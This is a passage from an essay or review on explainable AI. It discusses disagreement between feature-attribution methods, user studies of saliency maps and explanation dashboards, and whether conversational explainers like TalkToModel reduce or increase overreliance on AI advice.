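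The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants labelled as being at high or low risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features of several defendants in broadly opposite orders. How much the methods disagreed also depended on what counted as a feature. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked whole regions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90. The rankings of individual pixels by integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001.

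In an online study, 25 participants from universities and companies saw pairs of conflicting attributions for COMPAS predictions and chose which to rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input, a simple gradient method, in 7.0 per cent. About a third of their reasons were that one method had better theory behind it or was more recent. Another third were that one result matched the participant's intuition. This is a poor reason to trust an explanation of a model, because the model may not reason as people do. In 23 per cent of cases, participants said that LIME and SHAP were the methods to use for tabular data.

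Krishna and colleagues also report that, of the 14 participants who said they had met such conflicts, 12 (86 per cent) either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve them at work or did not know how to resolve them. The researchers did not tell participants who needed the explanation or why, so participants could hardly have chosen the attribution that best fitted a user's question.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends attribution methods by arguing that many of those reported to disagree compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". It recommends first checking that two methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their baselines and treatment of missing features, and then measuring the error from random sampling. The methods really disagree only if none of these accounts for the difference. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly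 traces conflicts to how methods remove features and handle interactions, and looks for groups of cases where the results agree.

These checks would resolve the conflict in the loan example, because the conflicting attributions use different baselines. But attributions can differ even when the baseline is the same. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that adds two features and cubes the sum. If one feature rises from 0 to 5 and the other from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 216. Integrated gradients attributes 180 of this to the larger feature and 36 to the smaller, while the Shapley value attributes 170 and 46. Each method follows from its own axioms, and an ordinary user is unlikely to ask a question that would decide between them.

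*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different attribution methods give more similar results. This may spare a data scientist some confusion, but agreement does not make an attribution relevant to the user's question, and *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* warns that methods that agree can all be wrong. *XALIGN* (2026) argues that users should investigate why explanations differ, because the differences can reveal how the model behaves. This advice is better suited to a data scientist with time to explore than to an applicant reading a letter.

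Attributions for the same prediction can also differ from one model to another. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case across 20 datasets. In 76.8 per cent of these pairs, at least one of the three most important features was different, and in 8.0 per cent all three were. In some cases the applicant's sex was among the top three for one model and not for the other, so an auditor would have flagged only one of the two models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones, so no complete ranking of the features can be both faithful and stable.

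On the output view, an attribution should change when the model does, because it must be faithful to the model. That dependence on the model matters more to an applicant who asks why the lender refused her, because she may be asking about her finances, while the attribution describes whichever model the lender happened to train.

### How much the output view has to concede

The simplest reply for a defender of the output view is that the attribution should state its baseline. "Compared with the average applicant, your income lowered your score by 20 points and your debts lowered it by 10" is true, and it doesn't imply that income would be the main reason in every comparison. Stating the baseline also takes very little effort, so a developer has little excuse for leaving it out.

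Stating the baseline doesn't help an applicant who wanted a different comparison, but the lender could compute one attribution per question and print all three rows of the table. Software can also search for useful comparisons automatically. Merrick and Taly did this for a model that predicts whether an adult earns over $50,000 a year. The model had given a well-educated person a surprisingly low score. They computed attributions for that person against many other people and grouped the comparisons that gave similar results. On average, education contributed only −0.01, but in one group, which made up 2.1 per cent of the comparisons, it contributed −0.47. The program found this contrast without anyone asking a question, although someone still had to decide whether it was worth showing.

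A later paper with the same main title, *The Explanation Game* (2025), defines a contrastive explanation without any baseline, as a smallest set of features that could alter the model's output if only they changed. The refused applicant has two such sets, her income and her debts, because she would be approved if either her income rose to 60 or her debts fell to 10. A program can list both before she asks anything, but she still has to decide which is more realistic for her to change.

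Proponents of the output view therefore have to give up the idea that each prediction has one correct attribution that can explain it. They can keep Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that the model alone determines the correct answer once someone has fixed the question. Zhong, whose framework also depends on the question, calls the computed results only "candidate evidence" and says that separate study is needed to establish whether they mean anything to a recipient.

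This doesn't show that the question has to come up in an exchange. Merrick and Taly write that the references must be "consciously chosen by the explainee", but in their Lending Club example they decided themselves that a rejected borrower would want a comparison with accepted applicants. They were probably right. A regulator could make the same decision for every lender in the country, and each refusal letter could then include an attribution that answers a sensible question that nobody had asked.

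Fixing the question in advance works less well if the user's question is unusual. An applicant who reads that comparison may reply that her sister earns the same, owes more and got a loan. The lender could not have printed a comparison with her sister, but an online form with boxes for another person's income and debts could produce one. The form would only need to accept her question, not hold a conversation or estimate what she understands. Similarly, the clinician with the chest X-ray wants a comparison with the same film without the fainter shadow. A film may contain dozens of faint marks, so she needs a way to point at the one she is asking about.

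## Whether people understand or decide better with a fixed map or attribution

An explanation that answers a question chosen in advance, such as a refusal letter, might still help most of the people who receive it. Researchers can test this by giving one-shot explanations to some people but not others and comparing the two groups. Most experiments measure how well people predict a model's output, spot its errors, or make decisions with its help. Fixed maps have helped people most with predicting output, especially when the model relied on something it should have ignored.

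### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output for a new case. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) gave 64 people this task in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Each participant looked at 14 photographs and predicted whether a network would detect a cat in seven of them and a horse in the other seven. For each prediction, participants could consult 12 similar photographs with the network's results. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and wrongly reported one in three. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map beside each example, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were judging.

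Participants with maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra photograph in 14. The maps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. When participants listed features they thought the network used, 83.9 per cent of those named by people with maps were things a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6 per cent for people without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background or picture quality. The maps may therefore have drawn attention away from things that also mattered, although Alqaraawi and colleagues could not tell whether this happened.

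Both groups' predictions were much less accurate when the network was wrong. Across all participants, 79.4 per cent of predictions were right when the network had correctly found the animal, 46.9 per cent when it had reported one that wasn't there, and 36.7 per cent when it had missed one. Participants expected the network to be right about two-thirds of the time, but the researchers had picked photographs on which it was right only 43 per cent of the time. Maps of missed animals were little use because they highlighted almost nothing.

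A larger experiment shows how much the benefit depends on what there is to learn. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online for *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's labels and then, without maps, predicted its labels for seven new images. During the study phase, some participants saw no maps, others saw maps from one of six attribution methods, and a control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image without using the network. This control was important because any extra picture might make people look more carefully.

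Each participant did one of three tasks. In the first, the network separated huskies from wolves by the background, mainly by whether there was snow. Half of its labels were wrong, so recognising the animals did not help participants predict the labels. In the second, the network sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and again half of its labels were wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round, where random guesses would be right about 50% of the time.

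| Task | No map | Map unrelated to the network | Maps from the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9 | 61.4 | 67.9 to 84.1 |
| Leaves | 78.6 | 80.2 | 79.5 to 86.3 |
| Foxes | 58.8 | 48.5 | 54.1 to 62.6 |

Across the three rounds, three methods were significantly better than no map on the huskies and wolves, three on the leaves, and none on the foxes.

Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on the foxes because a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Location is enough when the evidence is snow, but a fox's ears could matter for their size, shape or colour. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, and the foxes' regions looked very alike. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three tasks that also differed in other ways. Maps that did better on deletion tests,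 which measure faithfulness, were no more useful to people.

### Exposing a cue that should not matter

The result for huskies and wolves is the best evidence for fixed maps. People who had studied Grad-CAM maps scored 84.1 per cent, the highest score in the table and 21 points above people who had seen no maps. The people who studied the maps asked no questions, and nobody adapted the maps to them.

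The task came from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had used a similar classifier to test LIME. Their participants trusted the classifier less after seeing explanations. But according to Alqaraawi and colleagues, the same people judged the classifier first without explanations and then with them, so seeing the predictions a second time might alone have changed their minds. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate groups. They also measured whether participants could predict the network's labels, which is better evidence of understanding than a loss of trust.

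If the pneumonia program scored films by the metal marker at the edge, a developer could probably discover this by looking through a few dozen heat maps, long before any clinician used the program. This is a valuable use of maps, and a fixed explanation suits it because every viewer has the same question, the answer is a place in the image, and the same cue recurs across images.

The viewer also has to realise that the cue is irrelevant. Nearly everyone knows that snow does not make a dog a wolf, but faults in a table of data can be harder to recognise. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), researchers planted such faults and watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company look for them. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For a tenth of the high earners in the data, the researchers replaced the person's age with the average, 38, as a careless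 programmer might when filling in missing values. The model then became unusually likely to predict a high income for people aged exactly 38.

Five participants used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature so that people can read each feature's effect directly. Both tools showed the jump at 38, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems the researchers asked about, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. They were free to explore the data and the model, so they did not miss the problems for lack of opportunity to investigate. The study had no group without the tools, so it cannot establish whether the charts made participants less suspicious.

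### Spotting mistakes

A user often wants to know whether a particular output is wrong, which is harder than learning what a model generally relies on. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In one, participants saw a photograph of a bird and a Grad-CAM map for the network's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species name so that participants would have to rely on the map. Participants accepted 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones.

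Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage people to believe a model even when it is wrong. Their design does not quite establish this, because every participant saw an explanation. They compared the results with chance rather than with a group that saw no maps, reasoning that such a group would have had no basis for its judgments. That is reasonable, but participants might have accepted two-thirds of the predictions without maps too. The study does show that the maps gave people little help in telling right predictions from wrong ones.

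In a second, more informative task, participants saw four maps of the same photograph, one for each of four possible species, and tried to choose the map for the correct species. They succeeded 71.2 per cent of the time when the network had been right, but only 26.4 per cent when it had been wrong, which is about the rate expected from guessing. They also said which species they thought the network had chosen. When the network was wrong, they identified its choice 53.6 per cent of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

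People therefore learned something from the maps about the network's choice but almost nothing about which bird was in the photograph. A defender of the output view could say that we should expect no more from an account of a model. But catching the model's mistakes also requires knowledge of birds, which most of these participants lacked. Ornithologists might have done better with the same maps, because they could have judged whether the highlighted markings were typical of the species.

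People wanted explanations even though they got limited use from them. Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over the one they had used. On average, they wanted it to be more accurate by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. Participants also rated their own understanding lower after learning how they had scored.

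### Making decisions with the system's help

People can work well with a system without being able to predict its output, so some researchers measure the quality of the final decision. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) did this with beer reviews, book reviews, and law-school admission test questions, with about 100 people in each condition. In the beer and book tasks, each person judged whether 50 reviews were positive or negative. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw highlighted text. One of these groups saw a feature attribution, in which LIME highlighted the words that had counted most towards the AI's answer.

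For the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw its recommendations and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88 per cent. That difference was not significant, and adding explanations to the AI's confidence gave no significant benefit in the other two tasks either. If the researchers had only compared people who saw the highlights with people working alone, they would have found a gain of six points and might have credited the explanations with it.

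The averages also combine opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions, but more accurate on the book reviews. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews. If highlights persuade someone to follow one more good recommendation and one more bad one, their score stays the same but their overreliance increases. In a hospital, following the bad recommendation could do more harm than following the good one prevents.

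The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People followed the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. One likely reason is that people who doubt the AI still have to find the right answer themselves.

Alqaraawi and colleagues describe two experiments that give further reason for caution. Lai and Tan asked people to identify deceptive reviews and found that highlighted words increased their trust in the machine's predictions even when the words were chosen at random. Bussone and others found that primary care doctors who used a system to diagnose balance disorders came to rely on it too much when they received fuller explanations.

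The timing of an explanation may matter as much as its content. Mueller and colleagues (2021) summarise Alam's work on a simulated diagnosis system, in which explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or its diagnosis was changing. Written reasons did not make users more satisfied, although Alam had found that doctors often give such reasons when they explain a diagnosis. Users can be more trusting and satisfied without making better decisions, so Alam's result does not show that well-timed explanations improve care. It suggests, however, that averaging over many routine cases could hide an effect that occurs in only a few.

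The finding fits the naturalistic idea that people want explanations when something surprises them. But showing explanations only at critical moments is risky, because the beer and law experiments found that explanations could mislead people when the AI was wrong. Such a display would have to be better than the highlights in those experiments, or it would influence people mainly in the cases where highlights do the most harm.

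### The work that experiments leave to participants

Mueller and colleagues reviewed tests of explainable systems in 2019. Only a few of the tests began by telling participants how the system worked. Most left participants to piece it together themselves, and they concluded that such procedures "tacitly impose on the user the burden of self-explanation".

Participants in the husky experiment had to work out from the maps that the network relied on snow. This meant noticing a highlighted patch of ground in one photograph, finding a similar patch in the next, suspecting that the background mattered, and testing the idea on further examples. The maps made this reasoning much easier. The experiment therefore measured how well maps help people who are studying them for a test.

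Ordinary users may benefit less from the same maps than study participants do. Before each prediction, Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants, both with and without maps, to list two or three features they believed the network was sensitive to. This request resembles the prompts to self-explain that helped students in Chi's experiments. The researchers also paid a 50 pence bonus for each correct answer. A clinician with forty films to read has no prompt to list features, and she might glance at each map without forming a theory of how the program works.

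In a 2012 experiment by Kulesza and others, described in the 2019 review, people used a music recommender and tried to correct its choices. Those who were first given a fuller explanation of how it worked quickly formed sound mental models, while the other participants did not do so in five days. This is good evidence that explaining how a system works in general before people use it can improve their understanding. However, according to Mueller and colleagues, the participants who received the fuller explanation were no better at correcting the recommender, and the most successful of them may have learned to correct it by using it.

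### What a null result can mean

When a map or attribution fails to help, it may have been poor, the task may have been unsuitable, or the participants may have needed to ask questions. Researchers need the right comparisons to tell these causes apart.

To find out whether the explanation is at fault, researchers can replace it with a better or worse one. The 2019 review found no study that had included deliberately deficient explanations. Colin and colleagues later tested maps unrelated to the network, and *Interpreting Interpretability* included deficient explanations in a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the correct charts, but no less confidence in the explanations. They seem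 to have noticed that something was wrong and blamed the model.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* also tested replacing LIME's highlights with short, convincing phrases that one of the researchers chose from the beer and book reviews. People's decisions still did not improve significantly, so confusing highlights are unlikely to be the whole reason for the null result. But the researcher chose phrases that supported a given answer, whether or not the AI had relied on them. The phrases were easier to follow than the highlights but not more faithful, and they could not have revealed that the AI had reached its answer for a bad reason. The experiment did not test whether explanations that were both clear and faithful would have helped.

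Which map is better also depends on what it is for. *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) compared seven methods for explaining CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each of seven artworks, 33 participants marked the regions they associated with phrases such as "snake" or "Virgin Mary", then ranked the maps by how well they matched these marks. Grad-CAM and two related methods came near the bottom. Yet Grad-CAM was the best of Colin and colleagues' six methods at revealing that a network relied on snow. The two studies used different models and images, but they also measured different things. A map that matches what people expect to see is unlikely to reveal that a model relies on a different part of the image.

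Many of Schneider's participants also mistakenly marked other mourning women as the Virgin Mary in Botticelli's *Lamentation*. If CLIP had made the same mistake, a map that accurately showed it would have matched their marks and ranked highly, without anyone learning that the model was wrong. Schneider warns that a map can be easy to read without making the model transparent.

To check whether the task is at fault, researchers need evidence that people could have succeeded at it. Colin and colleagues used the same procedure for all three tasks and found a large benefit for the huskies and wolves, so the procedure could detect one. The foxes may still have been a poor test, because the network's errors might have followed no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples. If researchers knew what caused the errors, they could settle this by explaining the cause in plain words to another group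 of participants. If that group still could not predict the network's labels, the result for the foxes would not count against the maps.

A task can also misrepresent the explanation it is meant to test. Besides heat maps, Kim and colleagues tested networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored patches from training images. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues hid how strongly each patch matched and grouped the patches by species, so participants did not see the process the network actually used. They had simplified the displays after the full version of one method overwhelmed people in pilot studies. People may be unable to follow a complete explanation, but if they do poorly with a simplified one, the cause may be what the researchers removed. The objection does not apply to the Grad-CAM results.

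None of these experiments can show that participants needed an exchange. To test that, researchers would have to give two groups access to the same information and let only one group ask for it. The naturalistic and conversational views would predict the failure with the foxes, since a participant who could have asked "What is it about the ears?" might have learned the answer. But if Colin and colleagues are right that the maps lacked information about what the network had found, a developer might have helped participants just as much by printing the caption "narrow, pointed ears" beside every map.

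## Whether exploration and dialogue work better than a fixed explanation

A participant in the fox experiment who suspected that the ears mattered had no way to pursue the idea. With a different tool, she could have lengthened the ears in a photograph and run the network again, or asked the program what it had detected in that region. She could also have said that she thought the animal was a red fox and asked for the evidence for and against. Researchers have built tools that let users probe a model, question it, and get evidence for and against their own hypotheses. They mostly compare these tools with a dashboard or a recommendation alone, which makes it hard to tell how much the interaction itself contributes.

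### Probing the model

Adjustable replay, which Mueller and colleagues recommended in 2019, lets a user change part of a case and run it again. Suppose the clinician's X-ray program offers this. It gave her film a nodule score of 0.46, just under the cutoff of 0.50. She paints ordinary lung texture over the fainter shadow and reruns the film, and the score falls to 0.12. When she puts the shadow back in the lower part of the lung, the score rises to 0.63. The program evidently responded to the shadow, and it may give such shadows less weight near the top of the lung. She would need to try a few more films before relying on that.

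A heat map is a useful starting point here. The clinician's original map was for the pneumonia score. If she asks for a map of the nodule score instead, it highlights the fainter shadow, so she knows which of a dozen faint marks to cover first. The map only has to help her choose what to test, because she gets the answer by covering the mark and rerunning the model.

Users can also learn directly from replay what happens when a feature changes. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that many attributions cannot guarantee this information. As with deletion tests, though, covering the shadow with a black square could lower the score merely by making the film look strange.

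Exploratory debugging lets the user correct the model as well as investigate it. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested a version of this in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015). Their program sorted messages by whether they were about hockey or baseball. For each message, it showed which words had affected the prediction and by how much, a form of feature attribution. The user could then add or remove words or change their importance, and see the predictions change. Compared with people using a conventional learning program, participants understood the system 52 per cent better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

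The conventional program had neither the explanations nor the controls for adjusting words, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The controls probably mattered, since better mental models alone did not help people correct the music recommender in Kulesza's 2012 study. In the 2015 program, users could directly change anything the explanation revealed.

Hospitals are unlikely to let a single clinician reweight a diagnostic program. This kind of debugging suits developers, or users of personal software such as a mail filter, where a bad correction harms only the person who made it. Replay is safer for clinicians because it doesn't change the model.

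### Ranking explanations by the exploration they allow

Hoffman and colleagues' Scorecard ranks displays by how much they support a user's own reasoning, and it places probing well above a heat map. The descriptions below summarise its seven levels, with examples for the X-ray program.

| Level | What the user receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What the AI looked at | The heat map |
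| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | Films on which it correctly reported pneumonia |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | Films with oedema that it passed as clear |
| 4. AI reasoning | How it decides | It reports a finding when the score passes a cutoff |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got those cases wrong | It had few training films with shadows near the top of the lung |
| 6. Exploration | A way to change a case and see the effect | The clinician covers the shadow and reruns the film |
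| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to improve the system and its explanations | She marks a missed shadow, and the program learns from it |

A system gets the score of its most advanced feature, even if it lacks some lower-level ones. Hoffman and colleagues scored 34 systems described in articles from 2019 to 2021 and found that many still gave low-level explanations. The first two raters agreed on only about half of the scores. The team reached full agreement after three rounds of discussion, in which it also revised the definitions, so other raters might not agree as well.

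The ranking comes from theories of how people make sense of things, not from measurements of how much users learn at each level, so a higher level could teach some people less. In the husky experiment, participants saw maps beside images that the network had mislabelled. That display would be at level 3, but it was enough for them to discover that the network relied on snow. A replay tool that showed no maps or failures would be at level 6, but a user who never thought to change the background would learn nothing about snow from it.

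### From a typed question to a computed answer

To probe a model, the user has to know how to set up the experiment. A conversational explainer tries to set it up for her. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes one that works with any classifier for tabular data, such as patient records.

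One example concerns a model that predicts diabetes. The user asks how important body mass index (BMI) is for predictions about people over thirty. A language model translates the question into a short command in a special-purpose programming language. The command keeps the records with an age above 30, then ranks BMI among the features. Ordinary software runs the command and calculates an average rank of 2.86 out of eight for BMI. The system puts that number into a prewritten sentence. If the user then asks which features matter more "for these people", the new command reuses the last filter, so the answer still covers only people over thirty.

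Slack and colleagues designed the system so that the language model never writes the answer itself and replies contain only computed results. The system can also change every record in a group and report the effect. For example, raising the BMI of people over 30 by 10 increases the share of them predicted to have diabetes from 53.2 to 69.9 per cent.

A version for X-rays would need to match a phrase such as "the shadow at the top of the left lung" to a region of the film. It could then score the film again without that region and compare the new nodule score with the cutoff. A heat map would answer a specific question, such as "Which part of the film raised the pneumonia score?", and the clinician would see it only if she asked.

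The system also chooses among attribution methods for users, a choice that Krishna and colleagues found data scientists often made arbitrarily. It runs KernelSHAP and four settings of LIME, slightly changes the features that each ranks highest, and normally keeps the attribution whose top features affect the output most. This selects for faithfulness but doesn't establish which comparison the user had in mind, so a refused loan applicant could still receive an attribution against the wrong baseline.

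The system can also mistranslate a user's question. The best language model that Slack and colleagues tried produced exactly the right command for 76.8 per cent of test questions about diabetes and 63.5 per cent of those about credit. For questions that combined operations in ways the model's training examples had not covered, the figures were 51.2 and 44.6 per cent. After a mistranslation, the user can get a correct answer to a question they did not ask. The prewritten sentences give some protection because they restate which records the answer covers.

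Newer language models are better at translating users' questions into operations, but they still make troubling mistakes. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, tested six of them on 343 conversational turns about a heart disease classifier. The models chose the right operation and details in 72.0 to 89.8 per cent of cases. When a question didn't specify a patient, two of the models sometimes answered for patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so.

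### How users did with TalkToModel

Slack and colleagues asked 45 healthcare workers and 13 people trained in machine learning ten questions about the diabetes model. Each person answered five with TalkToModel and five with a popular point-and-click dashboard that offers similar analyses. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient's prediction. Participants could also answer that they could not tell.

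The healthcare workers answered 86.2 per cent of the questions with TalkToModel and 74.7 per cent with the dashboard. Of those answers, 91.8 and 66.1 per cent were right, so they correctly answered about 79 per cent of all the questions with TalkToModel and 49 per cent with the dashboard. Across both groups, the median time per question was 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard. Most people found TalkToModel easier, although only 53.8 per cent of the machine-learning group said they would be more likely to use it in future.

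The effect is large, but the task was narrow. The researchers supplied the questions, each question had a definite answer, and participants could consult the tool while they answered. The study shows that people can look up facts about a model faster by typing than by searching through tabs, but not that they can predict the model's next output or notice when it is wrong.

Part of the gain may also come from a fault in the dashboard. Healthcare workers made 47.4 per cent of their mistakes with it on two questions about which features mattered most for a single patient. Barbu and colleagues found the same problem in a trial where both interfaces used the same classifier and explanation methods. When asked which feature mattered most for a particular patient, four of five participants answered correctly with the chat, but with the dashboard all five named the feature that mattered most for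 patients in general. The dashboard showed the local and global rankings side by side, and two participants complained that they couldn't tell which one applied.

A clear heading over each chart might have prevented many of these mistakes without any conversation. The chat led one participant to make a different mistake, thinking that the language model answering her questions was also the model predicting heart disease. The trial had five usable participants out of ten recruits, so it can suggest such problems but not measure how common they are. The chat scored higher for ease of use but not for trust, and all three people the researchers interviewed wanted both interfaces in one tool.

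### Conversation and overreliance

A tougher test is whether conversation helps people decide when to follow the AI. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people, who each assessed ten loan applications. For each one, they judged whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time.

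One group saw only the advice. The others could also consult five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, the smallest change that would reverse the decision, and a form for trying out altered applications. The dashboard group opened these from tabs. Another group got the same explanations through a guided chat with buttons and menus. A third group with access to explanations used a version of that chat that also highlighted the features they had said influenced their own decision. The last group typed questions freely to an assistant built on GPT-4, which retrieved the explanations and rephrased them.

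| | Advice only | Dashboard | Guided chat | Chat about the user's criteria | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time in the study | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

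The groups did not differ significantly in how many correct decisions they made, and every group did worse than the AI would have done alone. Explanations of any kind made people follow the AI more, including when their own answer was right. The GPT-4 group did this most, giving up a correct answer in nearly nine out of ten cases where the AI contradicted it. These percentages are imprecise because the AI was right on 70 per cent of the ten applications, which left each participant only about three cases where this could happen. But the GPT-4 group still over-relied on the AI significantly more than the dashboard group did.

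The paper's abstract says that the conversational interface improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but neither difference was significant in the paper's own tests. The GPT-4 group scored significantly lower than the other groups with explanations on one objective measure of understanding. That measure compared the SHAP ranking with the three features that participants said had influenced their own decision. It partly measures agreement with the AI, because someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would score badly.

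He and colleagues suggest that both the dashboard and the chat gave people an illusion of understanding, which made them too confident in the AI. They added the GPT-4 condition after registering their plans for the experiment, so its results need confirmation.

These findings are compatible with TalkToModel's success. A person who wants to know which feature mattered for patient 49 is looking up a fact, and typing a question is a quick way to do that. Someone deciding whether to grant a loan must also judge whether the model's reasons are good. A chat can accurately list the model's reasons for a bad recommendation, and a user who can't see what is wrong with those reasons may become more willing to accept the recommendation.

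### Separating the exchange from the information

Unlike a bare heat map, a good answer in a chat is in words, may contain facts that the map lacks, and comes when the user asks for it. If people do better with the chat, any of these differences could be the reason, and only the last requires dialogue.

Written explanations can improve people's impressions even without dialogue. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts made with SHAP, LIME, saliency maps and other methods. Some charts came with a paragraph about them written by a language model. The text was fixed, so participants could not ask questions about it. It raised their ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*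 (2026), a study of fake reviews, participants preferred explanations written by a language model to highlighted words on all six scales. The advantage was largest for satisfaction and understandability and smallest for mental effort.

Both results are ratings, and people can feel that they understand a model without making better use of it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found in an experiment that a language model's explanations, however persuasive, did not meaningfully improve decisions compared with showing the AI's prediction alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that more persuasive explanations made people slower and worse at telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

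An experiment that compares a chat with an unexplained chart cannot show that the exchange caused any difference in results. The comparisons by He and colleagues and Barbu and colleagues are better controlled because both interfaces in each study used the same explanation methods, which isolates the effect of conversation as opposed to pointing and clicking. But their dashboards were also interactive and let users alter a case and see the result. Neither study included a group with a fixed explanation containing the same information, so neither shows whether people need interaction at all.

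*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) uses a design that comes closer. All participants explore the same dashboard, which graphs how much each feature contributed. Some can ask a conversational assistant for help reading the graphs, while others get a fixed page of questions and answers. The researchers wrote that page from common questions in a pretest and the topics the assistant was meant to cover. Afterwards, participants predict new cases and answer questions about the model and its errors. If the two groups did equally well, a fixed page could provide whatever was useful in the conversation.

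Another precaution is to remove the chat before the test. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants use a conversational system that guides them away from reading too much into an explanation, then answer questions without the system. One question is whether a feature is the most important one for all applicants, which an explanation of a single prediction cannot establish. Participants have to rely on what they have learned, whereas TalkToModel's users could look up each answer.

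Even a fixed page of common questions would leave out facts that came up only because a user asked something unusual. Researchers could control for this by giving a transcript of each conversation to a second person, who would then have the same information without having chosen the questions. If the people who asked the questions did better, that would be strong evidence that the exchange matters.

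### Chats that adapt to the user

These tests are about answering questions, which is only part of what Rohlfing and colleagues mean by building an explanation together. TalkToModel keeps track of which patients the user was discussing, but it does not estimate what she has understood. If she asks the same question again, she gets the same sentence, so an explanation given in a chat can still be one-shot in most important respects. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a hypothetical student, Kimi, who keeps misreading which term to isolate first in an algebra problem. Her AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation three times without detecting the mistake.

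Kalo and colleagues (2025), in *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, aim to adapt explanations more closely to each user. Provenance is the record of where a system's data came from and what each step did to the data. Their prototype gives a language model this record and the chat history, so the model can select the parts relevant to a particular user and add background where needed. The system it explains learns descriptions of categories, such as actors who have won an Oscar, from examples of members and non-members.

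Provenance could help the clinician if she suspects that the program never learned about faint shadows near the top of the lung. She can't find out what it trained on from a heat map or from replay, however many films she alters, but a record of the training images might show her. The record also limits what the assistant can properly claim in the chat. In one conversation from the prototype, a user asks what happens to an actor who won an Oscar for something other than acting, and the assistant replies that its information doesn't cover this.

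There is no evidence yet that the prototype helps people. Kalo and colleagues tested it on six kinds of user, such as a data sceptic and a curious citizen, but one language model played all the users and another scored the conversations. Average scores ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 out of 5 for correctness and from 3.2 to 4.0 for engagement. Kalo and colleagues acknowledge that such personas may not stand in for real people. A simulated citizen may ask sensible questions without having the misunderstandings that make explaining difficult, and the scores don't measure whether anyone came to understand the system.

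### Evidence for and against the user's own hypothesis

A chat about the model's reasons still focuses on the model's answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks this is the main mistake. He imagines two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always announces the right decision and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Most explainable AI works like Bluster. If the user disagrees with the recommendation and finds the reasons unconvincing, the system has little more to offer.

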